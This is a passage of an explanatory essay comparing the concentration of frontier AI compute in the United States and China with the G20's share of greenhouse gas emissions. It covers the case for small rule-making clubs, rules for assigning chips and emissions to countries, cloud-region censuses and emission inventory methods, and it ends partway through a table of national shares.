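# How concentrated frontier AI compute is compared with greenhouse gas emissions, and what that implies for small rule-making clubs

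## Emissions, compute and the case for small rule-making groups

A few countries cause most of some international problems. The largest economies, for example, release most of the gases that warm the planet. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be a similar case, because the compute, or processing power, needed to develop the most capable systems is mainly in two countries. Governments that want rules for such a problem can negotiate in a universal forum, open to all states, or the few countries that matter most can agree on terms among themselves as a club.

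The G20 economies, excluding the African Union, produced 77% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024. The United States and China received about 82% of the AI compute that chipmakers supplied from 2022 to mid-2026.

The emissions share comes from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 2025). Its next annual report put the share at 76%, according to *Emissions Gap Report 2026* in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The compute share is the sum of two estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. Epoch AI, a research institute, works out chip deliveries from customs records and production data. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, used the same data and put China below 10%, so the sum may be slightly under 82%.

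That is twenty members (nineteen countries and the European Union) compared with two. The comparison is imperfect even if the figures are accurate, because the emissions figure covers one year and the compute share covers four and a half years of deliveries. A country that hosts chips may also rent them to users abroad.

### Greenhouse gases and CO2-equivalent

Greenhouse gases trap heat in the atmosphere. *UNEP*, a Carbon Brief article (Tandon and Keating, 2025), lists the ones that UNEP counts: carbon dioxide (CO2), methane, nitrous oxide and industrial chemicals called fluorinated gases. CO2 from burning coal, oil and gas makes up about 69% of total emissions, and methane has the second-largest share. Clearing forests also releases CO2, which statisticians record separately as land-use emissions.

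Greenhouse gases differ in strength and in how long they last, so statisticians convert each one into CO2-equivalent (CO2e) before adding them up. CO2e is the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect over a fixed period, usually a hundred years. Over a century, a tonne of methane traps roughly 28 times as much heat as a tonne of CO2. Because methane breaks down within a decade or so, its multiplier is higher over twenty years, at roughly 80, and countries with many cattle or leaking gas wells look like much bigger emitters when that period is used.

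The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2e (±5.5 billion) in 2025, according to the UNEP assessment that Down To Earth summarised. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, and much of it stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the world's total emissions over time. Tandon and Keating cite UNEP's estimate that lowering global temperature by a tenth of a degree would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of CO2 from the atmosphere, as much as the world emits in five years.

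### AI chips, FLOP and the H100-equivalent

Training and running an AI model consists mostly of simple arithmetic on an enormous scale. AI chips are processors that do this arithmetic in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

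Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the size of a training run in total FLOP. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) put the speed of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Colossus belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 Nvidia chips, most of them H100s. That works out to about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations a second, for each chip.

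AI chips vary in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, as they do with greenhouse gases. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion changes estimates of each country's share. According to Banyan Hill, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power. Rated speed is only a rough guide to usefulness, because memory and the links between chips also limit what a cluster can do. Pilz and colleagues list this as a limitation of their data, since theoretical performance does not necessarily match usefulness for large-scale training.

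### Why frontier training needs so much compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training begins with random weights. The developer feeds in text in small pieces called tokens, the model predicts each next token, and the training software calculates how to adjust every weight so that the prediction improves. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six FLOP per weight per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the corrections:

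total FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the sizes that Meta reported in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At full rated speed, one H100 would need more than 1,100 years and Colossus about two days. In practice Colossus would take several times longer, because real training runs reach only part of the rated speed.

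Developers keep increasing training compute because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, a run uses 16 to 25 times as much compute as one two years earlier. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI breakdown that attributes about 40% of the growth to using more chips, 33% to training for longer and 27% to better chips.

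More chips require more money and electricity. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Pilz and colleagues project that, if the trends continue, the leading machine in 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Very few companies could pay for that, and few countries have a grid that could supply it. The rapid growth is already visible, since Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2, a newer site in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre.

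Training the most capable models, known as frontier training, uses only part of all AI compute. Much of the rest answers users' requests or runs other companies' products. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Frontier training seems to be even more concentrated than compute in general. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch's database of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. His chart assigns compute to the countries associated with each model, which may not be where the chips are.

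Governments care about compute partly because it is physical. Anyone can copy a finished model's weights over a network, but a cluster of 100,000 chips is expensive, bulky and uses a lot of power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose duties on developers whose models pass a set amount of training compute, as Epoch AI describes.

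### Universal forums and clubs

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the standard example of a universal forum. Governments adopted it in 1992, nearly every state has joined, and the 2015 Paris Agreement operates under it. Its parties never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus, which gives small states a voice but lets a few determined objectors hold up the rest. Wide membership has not made countries comply on time. Tandon and Keating report that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate plans.

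The example for emissions is the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate, a club of seventeen large economies that includes China, the United States, the European Union and India. The United States first convened it in 2009. That year the writer Moisés Naím made the general case for such groups in *Foreign Policy*, arguing that negotiators should look for the smallest number of countries whose participation would have the largest effect on a problem.

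Diplomats call this approach minilateralism. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* contrasts it with near-universal bodies such as the UN and the World Health Organization, which work through formal treaties and aim for legitimacy and comprehensiveness. Small groups give up some of both for speed, and their members need only share an interest, not a worldview. For example, the leaders of I2U2, a partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, held their first summit less than a year after the group formed. The summit is better evidence that four governments can meet quickly than that they can agree on burdensome rules. The article also acknowledges that small groups often make voluntary commitments with no means of enforcement, and that a change of leader can undo them.

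### The argument for a small club

Supporters of clubs argue that a group responsible for most of a problem can solve it, and that fewer parties bargain more easily. If that is true of twenty emitters, it should be even more true of two compute holders. The argument also assumes, though its supporters say so less often, that the members have the right to decide for everyone else. Any of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

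Coverage is the share of world emissions or world compute that a group's members account for. Its use is easy to show with arithmetic. If a club with coverage C cuts its emissions by a fraction R, and a fraction L of that cut reappears in other countries, then

world reduction = C × R × (1 − L)

Leakage is the share of members' cuts that reappears as emissions elsewhere, because factories move or because fuel that members stop buying becomes cheaper for outsiders. According to UNEP's 2026 assessment, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to keep the overshoot of the 1.5°C limit as small as possible. If the G20 covers 76% of emissions and outsiders' emissions stay flat, it would have to cut its own by 59% with no leakage, or 66% with 10% leakage. High coverage makes it possible for a club to deliver the global cut, but doing so would still be expensive.

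The formula suits emissions because every tonne adds to the same total. Whether it suits AI depends on what makes AI dangerous. If harm grows with the overall amount of AI activity, 82% coverage deals with most of it. If a single developer with enough compute could cause a disaster, coverage matters less than whether anyone outside the club can assemble that much. If 18% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 were outside the club, that would be about 2.9 million, not far below the combined holdings of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those chips are spread over many owners and countries, which makes a rival frontier project harder but does not rule one out.

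Holding compute is also different from controlling its supply. Taiwan makes most of the chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. A club that chose members only by how much compute they hold would leave out both Taiwan and the Netherlands.

The bargaining claim rests on how quickly complexity grows with numbers. Among n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs whose interests someone has to reconcile. Under consensus, each party also has a veto. Suppose each is 95% likely to accept a given draft and they decide independently:

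| Parties | Pairs | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 17 | 136 | 42% |
| 200 | 19,900 | under 0.01% |

Large groups can reach agreement more easily than this suggests, because states bargain in blocs, trade concessions across issues and face pressure not to be the last to object. Small groups can also do much worse. If two rivals are each only 30% likely to accept, the chance of a deal is 9%, far below that of seventeen fairly willing parties. Who the members are can matter more than how many there are, and the two largest compute holders are strategic competitors. Small membership has not guaranteed agreement elsewhere. The G20 coordinated the response to the 2008 financial crisis, but the World Economic Forum notes that it struggles at times to reach consensus.

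The bargaining claim has a second part, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When many parties share a benefit, each receives a small part of it and is tempted to let the others contribute. In a small group, a member's own part may be large enough to make contributing worthwhile. This works only if those who contribute also benefit, and large emitters do not necessarily suffer a large share of climate damage. Compute raises the same difficulty, since a country that leads in AI keeps much of the profit while others bear some of the risk.

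Coverage identifies who causes a problem, but some philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision has a right to a say in it, a view known as the all-affected principle. The least developed countries contributed 3% of the rise in emissions between 2023 and 2024, excluding land use, but warming affects them too. Likewise, a country without any large data centres can suffer a cyberattack launched with a model trained elsewhere.

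Defenders of clubs reply that a universal forum protects nobody if it agrees on nothing, and that members who restrain only themselves impose nothing on outsiders. The second argument is persuasive for strict rules but much less so for lax ones, because outsiders live with the consequences of a weak limit they had no part in setting. It also fails once members start deciding what outsiders may have, as the United States already does through export controls on AI chips. A club of compute holders could extend this practice.

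## Deciding what counts as a country's share

Comparing countries' shares of emissions and compute requires rules for assigning each tonne of gas and each chip to a country. UNEP's 77% for the G20 is based on where the gases were emitted. Epoch AI's shares for the United States and China are based on the country where the chips ended up. Both rules are defensible, but so are others, and a country's share can be large under one rule and very small under another.

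### Four ways to assign emissions

A Chinese blast furnace might use Australian coal to make a tonne of steel, releasing about two tonnes of CO2, and a German carmaker might then build that steel into a car for a German buyer.

On a territorial basis the two tonnes belong to China, because the furnace is there. Governments report to the UNFCCC this way. The main argument for the rule is that a government can tax or close a furnace on its own soil and can estimate the emissions from its own fuel statistics. But national totals leave out fuel for international flights and shipping, which governments list separately, and a country can lower its total by importing steel it used to make.

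A consumption basis assigns the same two tonnes to Germany:

consumption emissions = territorial emissions + emissions embodied in imports − emissions embodied in exports

Economists estimate embodied emissions from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, at home and abroad. These estimates reveal leakage, because a country's total changes little if it closes its mills and imports steel instead. But they are less precise, because the tables are published late and average over whole industries. Germany also has no authority over a Chinese steel mill, though it can tax the imports at the border, and China keeps the wages and profits from making the steel.

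Counting emissions where fossil fuels are extracted moves the coal's CO2 to Australia. The change is large for Norway, which exports almost all the oil and gas it pumps. Its customers release roughly ten times as much CO2 by burning them as Norway emits at home. Supporters of counting this way argue that regulators have fewer companies to watch, because far fewer extract fuel than burn it. The usual objection is that a mill that can't get Australian coal will buy coal elsewhere.

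Cumulative counting adds up emissions since industrialisation, usually from 1850. It is a choice about time rather than place, so it can be combined with any of the other three methods. It fits the physics, because warming depends on total emissions over time, and it is fairer to countries that industrialised late. China emits more than twice as much each year as the United States, but the United States has emitted more since 1850. Critics object that people in 1900 did not know the harm they were doing, that borders have moved, and that early records are sparse.

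### Four ways to assign compute

The simplest way to assign compute to countries is by location. Data centres are large and fixed, and chips often cross a customs border to reach them. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), which studies where cloud companies keep their AI chips, gives the legal reason for starting with location. Every state has authority over its own territory, and that is the easiest kind of authority to enforce.

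The location of chips may not show who controls them, however, and the obvious alternative is to assign them to the country where their owner has its headquarters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* counts this way, crediting rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and not to its customer. Ownership can be unclear because technology companies own some large data centres jointly with developers and outside investors, so Epoch AI assigns chips informally, without strict legal criteria.

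Counting by user assigns rented compute to the company that rents it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers use, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs. They rent it, mostly from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Since those cloud companies are American too, counting by user instead of owner changes the companies' shares but not the national total. The choice affects a country's share only when a lease crosses a border. Counting by user is also less certain, because cloud companies rarely disclose what each customer uses. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100e.

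The last basis assigns compute to the developer of the trained model. Poleg uses it in his chart, adding up the training compute of the models published each year and dividing a joint model's compute equally among the countries involved. This comes closest to measuring which countries produce frontier AI, but it leaves out the large amount of compute used to answer users' requests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the rest for research and training.

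### One cluster under each rule

Suppose 100,000 chips are running in a data centre in Malaysia. A Singapore company owns them and rents them all to a Chinese developer, which is training a model. An American company designed the chips.

| Counting basis | State credited | What that state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Cut the power or seize the machines |
| Owner's headquarters | Singapore | Order the company to shut the cluster down |
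| User | China | Order the developer to stop using it |
| Model's developer | China | Stop the project or block the model's release |

Malaysia is the only state that could switch the chips off without anyone's cooperation. Singapore could issue an order, but it would need the company to obey and Malaysia not to interfere. China could end this training run, but the owner could then rent the chips to someone else the same week.

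The United States gets no share on any of the four bases. It still has influence because it can deny the Singapore company the spare parts, software updates and next generation of chips it will want. Denying them would work slowly and would not stop a run already under way, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no remote kill switch. The lease may not break American rules either. Epoch AI describes Chinese use of cloud compute outside China as generally permitted under current US export controls, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions checks.

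Small changes to the case would again change which country gets credit. If the Chinese company trained the model jointly with a French laboratory, Poleg's method would give France half the credit. If the Chinese company sublet some of the chips to an Indonesian app maker, anyone counting by user would have to decide which of the two companies was the user.

Real clusters resemble the invented one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, includes clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty among them is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The newsletter estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100e, about 1 million of them abroad. Counting by location would leave that million out of China's total.

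Sources disagree on whether the rented million is useful for frontier training. ChinaTalk doubts it, arguing that the delay between China and a distant data centre rules out large training runs. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that developers could usually send training work to American data centres without a significant loss of performance, and that delay matters mainly for applications such as voice assistants. The experts' view is more convincing, because the heavy traffic during training is between chips inside the cluster, not between the cluster and its user. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

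### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

Counting emissions by territory corresponds to counting compute by chip location, and counting by consumption corresponds to counting by the user of rented capacity. With both emissions and compute, an activity in one country can serve people in another. Counting by extraction has no exact equivalent among the four compute bases, but the closest is counting by the nationality of the chip's designer. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) treats the designer's nationality as a third level of control, alongside location and ownership. By this count, the Malaysian cluster would be American. A chip supplier is in a stronger position than a coal supplier, because a mill can buy coal from many countries but a developer has few places to buy advanced chips.

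Assigning compute to the developer's country is a little like counting cumulative emissions, because a trained model, like CO2 in the air, outlasts the activity that produced it. But a model from 2020 adds little to what today's systems can do, while CO2 emitted in 1920 still warms the planet.

Emissions are a flow, measured in tonnes a year, and the flow accumulates in the air. Compute is a stock of machines, and the better comparison is with a country's power stations. Like power stations, chips cause nothing while idle. The counterpart of yearly emissions would be the FLOP performed in a year:

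yearly FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × seconds in a year × share of that speed actually used

One H100 running at full capacity for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Calculating a country's total would require knowing how heavily the chips in every data centre are used, and outsiders can rarely find out even how many chips there are. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each location as highly confidential, and none of Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees would or could supply a figure. Analysts therefore count hardware instead of the computation it performs.

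The stock of AI compute changes very quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60% of all the compute ever delivered arrived in the past twelve months (1 − 1/2.5). Cumulative CO2 emissions grow much more slowly. People have emitted around 2,600 billion tonnes since 1850 and add about 40 billion a year, or 1.5%.

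A country that had no AI chips a year ago but has since bought 30% of those delivered worldwide would already hold 18% of the world's stock. A country that began causing 30% of yearly CO2 emissions would account for less than 0.5% of the cumulative total after a year. A list of the main compute holders can therefore be out of date within two years, while a list of the main historical emitters stays accurate for decades.

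Chips also leave the stock when they fail or when their owners replace them with models that do more work for the same electricity. ChinaTalk's estimate adds up the chips acquired without subtracting those that have burned out. Epoch AI counts most chips at delivery, weeks or months before some of them start running.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

In the invented case, location and ownership pointed to different countries. To find out how often that happens, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They were interested in the legal consequences. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it also has some jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. A government can therefore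 have some legal power over machines in another country if one of its companies operates the data centre.

The researchers searched 193 countries and found projects in 123. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each country, then turned to Google and industry databases when it gave no clear answer. They checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. A company counted as the operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Because few projects disclose their chips, the researchers used reported investment as a stand-in for compute. Investment in the projects, some of them only planned, totals $360 billion.

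| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (neither American nor Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the investment, so their sites are much larger than average. Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate projects representing about 53% of the investment. That figure counts Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the share is about 49%.

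They then estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim some jurisdiction over. They start from 54% of capacity on American soil, a figure from Synergy Research Group, and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76% is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. It treats every project without a known operator as beyond American reach. If those projects have the same mix of operators as the others, American companies run 75% of foreign investment and the total rises to about 89%. But public information on Chinese data centres is scarce, and adding the missing ones would lower the total. Synergy's 54% describes the largest cloud companies' data centres, not AI chips specifically. The search question may also have skewed the sample towards well-publicised deals with American cloud providers, because it mentioned "sovereign"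 projects and partnerships with large companies.

A legal claim is also weaker than control. Richardson and colleagues stress that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country can all claim authority over one site, and that the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Their data is good evidence, however, that a government that builds data centres at home to escape foreign control often ends up with a foreign operator. The chips are also foreign, since every AI project whose processor type the researchers could identify used American designs.

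### The census of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and colleagues instead located compute using what cloud companies tell their customers. Customers of a public cloud, a service open to anyone who pays, have to choose a region, which is a group of connected data centres near a named city. The researchers listed every region that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips.

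China had 27 such regions and the United States 22, but the United States had more regions with advanced chips. Eighteen American regions offered the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, compared with nine in China. Eight American regions offered the newer H100, and no Chinese region did.

The researchers sorted countries by their best chip. The "Compute North" was the 17 countries, including the United States and China, that had an A100 or H100, because those chips suit training. The "Compute South" was another 13 that had nothing better than the 2017 V100, which can still run finished models. Everywhere else was a "Compute Desert". A Compute North government could, for instance, demand an audit before a developer trains a model in its territory, while a Compute South government could at most control which models run there.

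The categories show who has any such computing power, but they are poor measures of how much, because one region might hold a hundred chips and another a hundred thousand. The census also omitted Google's TPUs and the clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves. The interviewees thought that American regions probably had more chips of each type, so a full count would widen the gap between countries. The categories are also based on a single month, so they go out of date. The United Arab Emirates was in the Compute Desert in 2023 and has since begun building one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States.

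Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the exercise in 2025 with three European providers added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. Of these regions, 27 were in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. When the regions are counted by the provider's nationality instead, American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Europe's count falls partly because the sample left out many small local providers.

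The OECD's *AI compute* dataset now automates this kind of census by querying the cloud companies' systems directly, and it grades each site by its most capable chip. But counting sites still has the same weakness. The A100 and the much newer B200 share the top grade, although the B200 is rated about eight times as fast.

### Choosing a unit

Even once the basis is settled, a country's share depends on the unit. In a hypothetical case, country A has a million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, and country B has 300,000 H100s.

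| Unit | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | A |
| Rated speed (H100e) | 150,000 | 300,000 | B |
| Inference, if an H20 matches an H100 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | A |
| Power drawn by the chips | 400 MW | 210 MW | A |

Chip counts are easy to explain, but weak hardware can inflate them. Rated speed corrects for that and is the best guide of the four to training capacity. H100e figures depend on the number format used to compare chips. Epoch AI uses peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that trades precision for speed, and 16-bit speed for chips that cannot handle 8-bit numbers. Manufacturers supply the peak speeds, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Huawei's chips, the largest part of China's domestic supply, reach theirs.

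Inference, the work of running a finished model for its users, depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed but unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at inference. An H100e total can therefore understate how many users a country's chips could serve. Inference performance also varies with the model and the software, so no single conversion rate suits every case.

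Megawatts are the easiest unit for outsiders to check, since a large data centre needs a grid connection or its own generators. OpenAI has disclosed that its compute rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold increase. Epoch AI estimates that the company's H100e grew faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Measuring in megawatts therefore overstates the share of countries with older or less efficient chips. Analysts also have to state what the figure includes, because a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone.

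None of these units measures how the chips are connected. A country with 100,000 H100e at one site can attempt a training run that would be much harder for a country with the same total spread across fifty separate buildings.

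## Measuring national emissions

Statisticians calculate a country's total emissions from records of what people burn, mine, farm and clear, because no instrument measures the total. They follow guidelines that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, wrote for governments. The current guidelines date from 2006, with a refinement in 2019.

### From fuel records to tonnes of gas

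The basic formula is the same for every source:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are the amounts of an activity in a year, such as the tonnes of coal burned or the number of cattle kept. An emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity.

Suppose a power station burns 2 million tonnes of ordinary bituminous coal a year. The IPCC's default values for that grade are 25.8 gigajoules (GJ) of heat per tonne and 94.6 kg of CO2 per gigajoule:

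2,000,000 tonnes × 25.8 GJ × 94.6 kg ≈ 4.9 million tonnes of CO2

The plant's methane and nitrous oxide would add less than 1% to that. The compilers of a national inventory repeat the calculation for every fuel and every other source, such as cement kilns, livestock and landfills, then add up the results.

The calculation uses heat because the heat in a tonne of coal varies so much. The IPCC's range for this one grade is 19.9 to 30.5 gigajoules per tonne, which would put the plant's emissions between 3.8 and 5.8 million tonnes. The CO2 released per unit of heat varies by only about 5% either way. A country that tests its coal's heat content therefore gets a much more accurate estimate than one that only weighs its coal. The guidelines allow default factors for countries that have nothing better, national factors for those that do, and measurements at individual plants as the most demanding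 option.

The choice of emission factor can greatly change the estimate for a large country. Zhu Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2015 that the emission factors for Chinese coal were on average 40% lower than the IPCC defaults. They also concluded that China had used about 10% more energy than its national statistics recorded. Although the energy correction raised their estimate, their figure for China's 2013 emissions was still 14% below those in the main international datasets, a difference larger than Japan's yearly total.

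### Why fossil CO2 is easier to count than methane or land use

Companies already keep good records of fossil fuels because they weigh, sell and pay tax on them. Nearly all the carbon in a fuel turns into CO2, whatever kind of boiler burns it. Statisticians can also check a country's total fuel use, because the fuel it produces and imports, minus what it exports or stores, should match what its power stations, drivers and factories report using.

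Methane escapes from leaking pipes, rice paddies, rubbish tips and the stomachs of cattle, so there are no sales records from which to calculate emissions. Its emission factors depend heavily on local conditions. The 2006 guidelines assume that a North American dairy cow gives off 128 kg a year and an African one 46 kg. Leaks are even harder to estimate, because a small number of faulty wells and valves can release much of the total. In *Science* in 2018, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated that methane emissions from the American oil and gas industry were about 60% higher than in the US government's inventory.

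To estimate emissions from land use, statisticians multiply the area of forest cleared by the carbon each hectare held, then subtract the carbon that regrowing trees absorb. The cleared area and the carbon per hectare are both uncertain.

The IPCC's 2022 assessment gave a range for each group of gases, at 90% confidence. The table applies those ranges to 2024 emissions, using the breakdown by gas in the *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database. The land-use figure is UNEP's world total of 57.7 billion tonnes, which includes land use, minus EDGAR's total of 53.2 billion, which excludes it.

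| Source | Billion tonnes CO2e, 2024 | Uncertainty | In billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2 | 39.6 | ±8% | ±3.2 |
| Methane | 9.5 | ±30% | ±2.9 |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.6 | ±60% | ±1.5 |
| Fluorinated gases | 1.5 | ±30% | ±0.4 |
| Land-use CO2 | 4.5 | ±70% | ±3.2 |

Land use causes only 8% of emissions but adds as much uncertainty as all coal, oil and gas combined. If the five errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives about 5.5 billion tonnes, the same margin UNEP attaches to its 2025 total.

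Estimates of national emissions are most reliable for countries whose emissions come mainly from burning fuel, such as China and the United States. They are much less reliable for countries where most emissions come from cattle or deforestation, such as Brazil.

### Who reports and who estimates independently

Developed countries send the UNFCCC a full inventory every year, with data that may be up to two years old. UNFCCC (2026) counted 42 inventories received by 7 August 2026, with data to 2024. Most developing countries report every two years, and the poorest countries and small islands can choose when to report. China's first report under these rules, submitted at the end of 2024, had data only to 2021. Developed countries can be late too, and the United States missed its deadline for the first time in 2025.

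Independent datasets fill the gaps in countries' own inventories. EDGAR, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs with the International Energy Agency (IEA), applies the IPCC method uniformly to every country, covering all the main gases for each year since 1970. The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, publishes a yearly Global Carbon Budget that covers only CO2. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies, adds up emissions from individual power stations, factories and other sites, which it estimates partly from satellite images. For its 2025 report, UNEP combined EDGAR, the Global Carbon Budget and countries' own inventories instead of measuring emissions itself.

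Comparing two datasets starts with checking that they cover the same gases, sectors and territory. For example, the *Emissions Database for Global Atmospheric Research* (EDGAR, 2026) puts the world's fossil CO2 in 2025 at 39.96 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Budget's figure, as reported in The Indian Express' *CO2 emissions from fossil fuels projected to decline in 2026* (2026), is 38.4 billion. About half of that 4% gap arises because hardened cement slowly takes CO2 back out of the air, and only the Global Carbon Budget subtracts it. The remaining gap of about 2% is reassuring, but the two datasets could still share errors. EDGAR relies on energy statistics that governments supply to the IEA, and the Global Carbon Budget uses developed countries' own inventories, so a government that misreports its coal could distort both figures.

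Estimates of land-use emissions differ much more. *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (Pollution Online, 2026), a reprint of the Commission's announcement of the new EDGAR data, puts net land-use emissions at 0.9 billion tonnes for 2025. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Budget, 2026) puts total CO2 emissions at 42.8 billion tonnes for the same year. Subtracting fossil emissions leaves about 4.4 billion tonnes for land use, nearly five times the EDGAR figure.

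Most of this difference comes from definitions. Trees grow faster when the air holds more CO2, and national inventories generally credit the extra growth in managed forests to the country. The Global Carbon Project treats it as a natural response and counts only the direct effects of clearing and planting. Governments with large forests benefit from the inventory rule. According to UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026), developed countries' emissions fell by 31.0% between 1990 and 2024 excluding land use, and by 38.9% including it.

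Datasets also differ on small yearly changes. EDGAR shows the largest rise in 2025 in the United States, at 2.2%. Climate TRACE (2026) shows American emissions nearly flat and the largest rise in Russia, at 51.6 million tonnes according to Down To Earth's *GHG emissions reached all-time high in 2025*. In UNEP's preliminary data, as summarised in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Russia's emissions fell. A change of 1 or 2% is within the margin of error, so a rule that rewarded or punished countries for one year's change would often do so wrongly.

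### The latest shares

Dividing a country's emissions by the world total gives the wrong share if only one of the figures includes land use. UNEP includes land use in its headline totals but not in its comparison of countries, as Tandon and Keating note. China's 15.6 billion tonnes in 2024 were therefore 29% of the comparable world total of 53.2 billion. Dividing by the headline total of 57.7 billion would incorrectly give 27%.

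The same mismatch affects the G20. Its 77% share corresponds to about 41 billion tonnes, or only 71% of the headline total. According to Business Standard's *India likely to meet climate targets* (2026), UNEP's newer report puts the G20's share at 76% for 2025 and the world average at 6.4 tonnes per person. For 8.2 billion people, that average gives about 52 billion tonnes, well below the headline 58.4 billion, so the per-person figures also leave out land use.

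The table gives 2024 tonnages from UNEP's 2025 report, as listed by Science Japan. The 2025 shares for China, the United States and India are EDGAR figures reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026), and the EU's share comes from the Commission's announcement. The last column uses EDGAR's 2024 figures for each country, with the G20 members added together.

| Emitter | Billion tonnes CO2e, 2024 | Share of all gases, 2024 | Share of all gases, 2025 | Share of fossil CO2, 2024 |
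|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.6 | 29% | 29.5% | 33% |
| United States | 5.9 | 11% | 11.1% | 12% |
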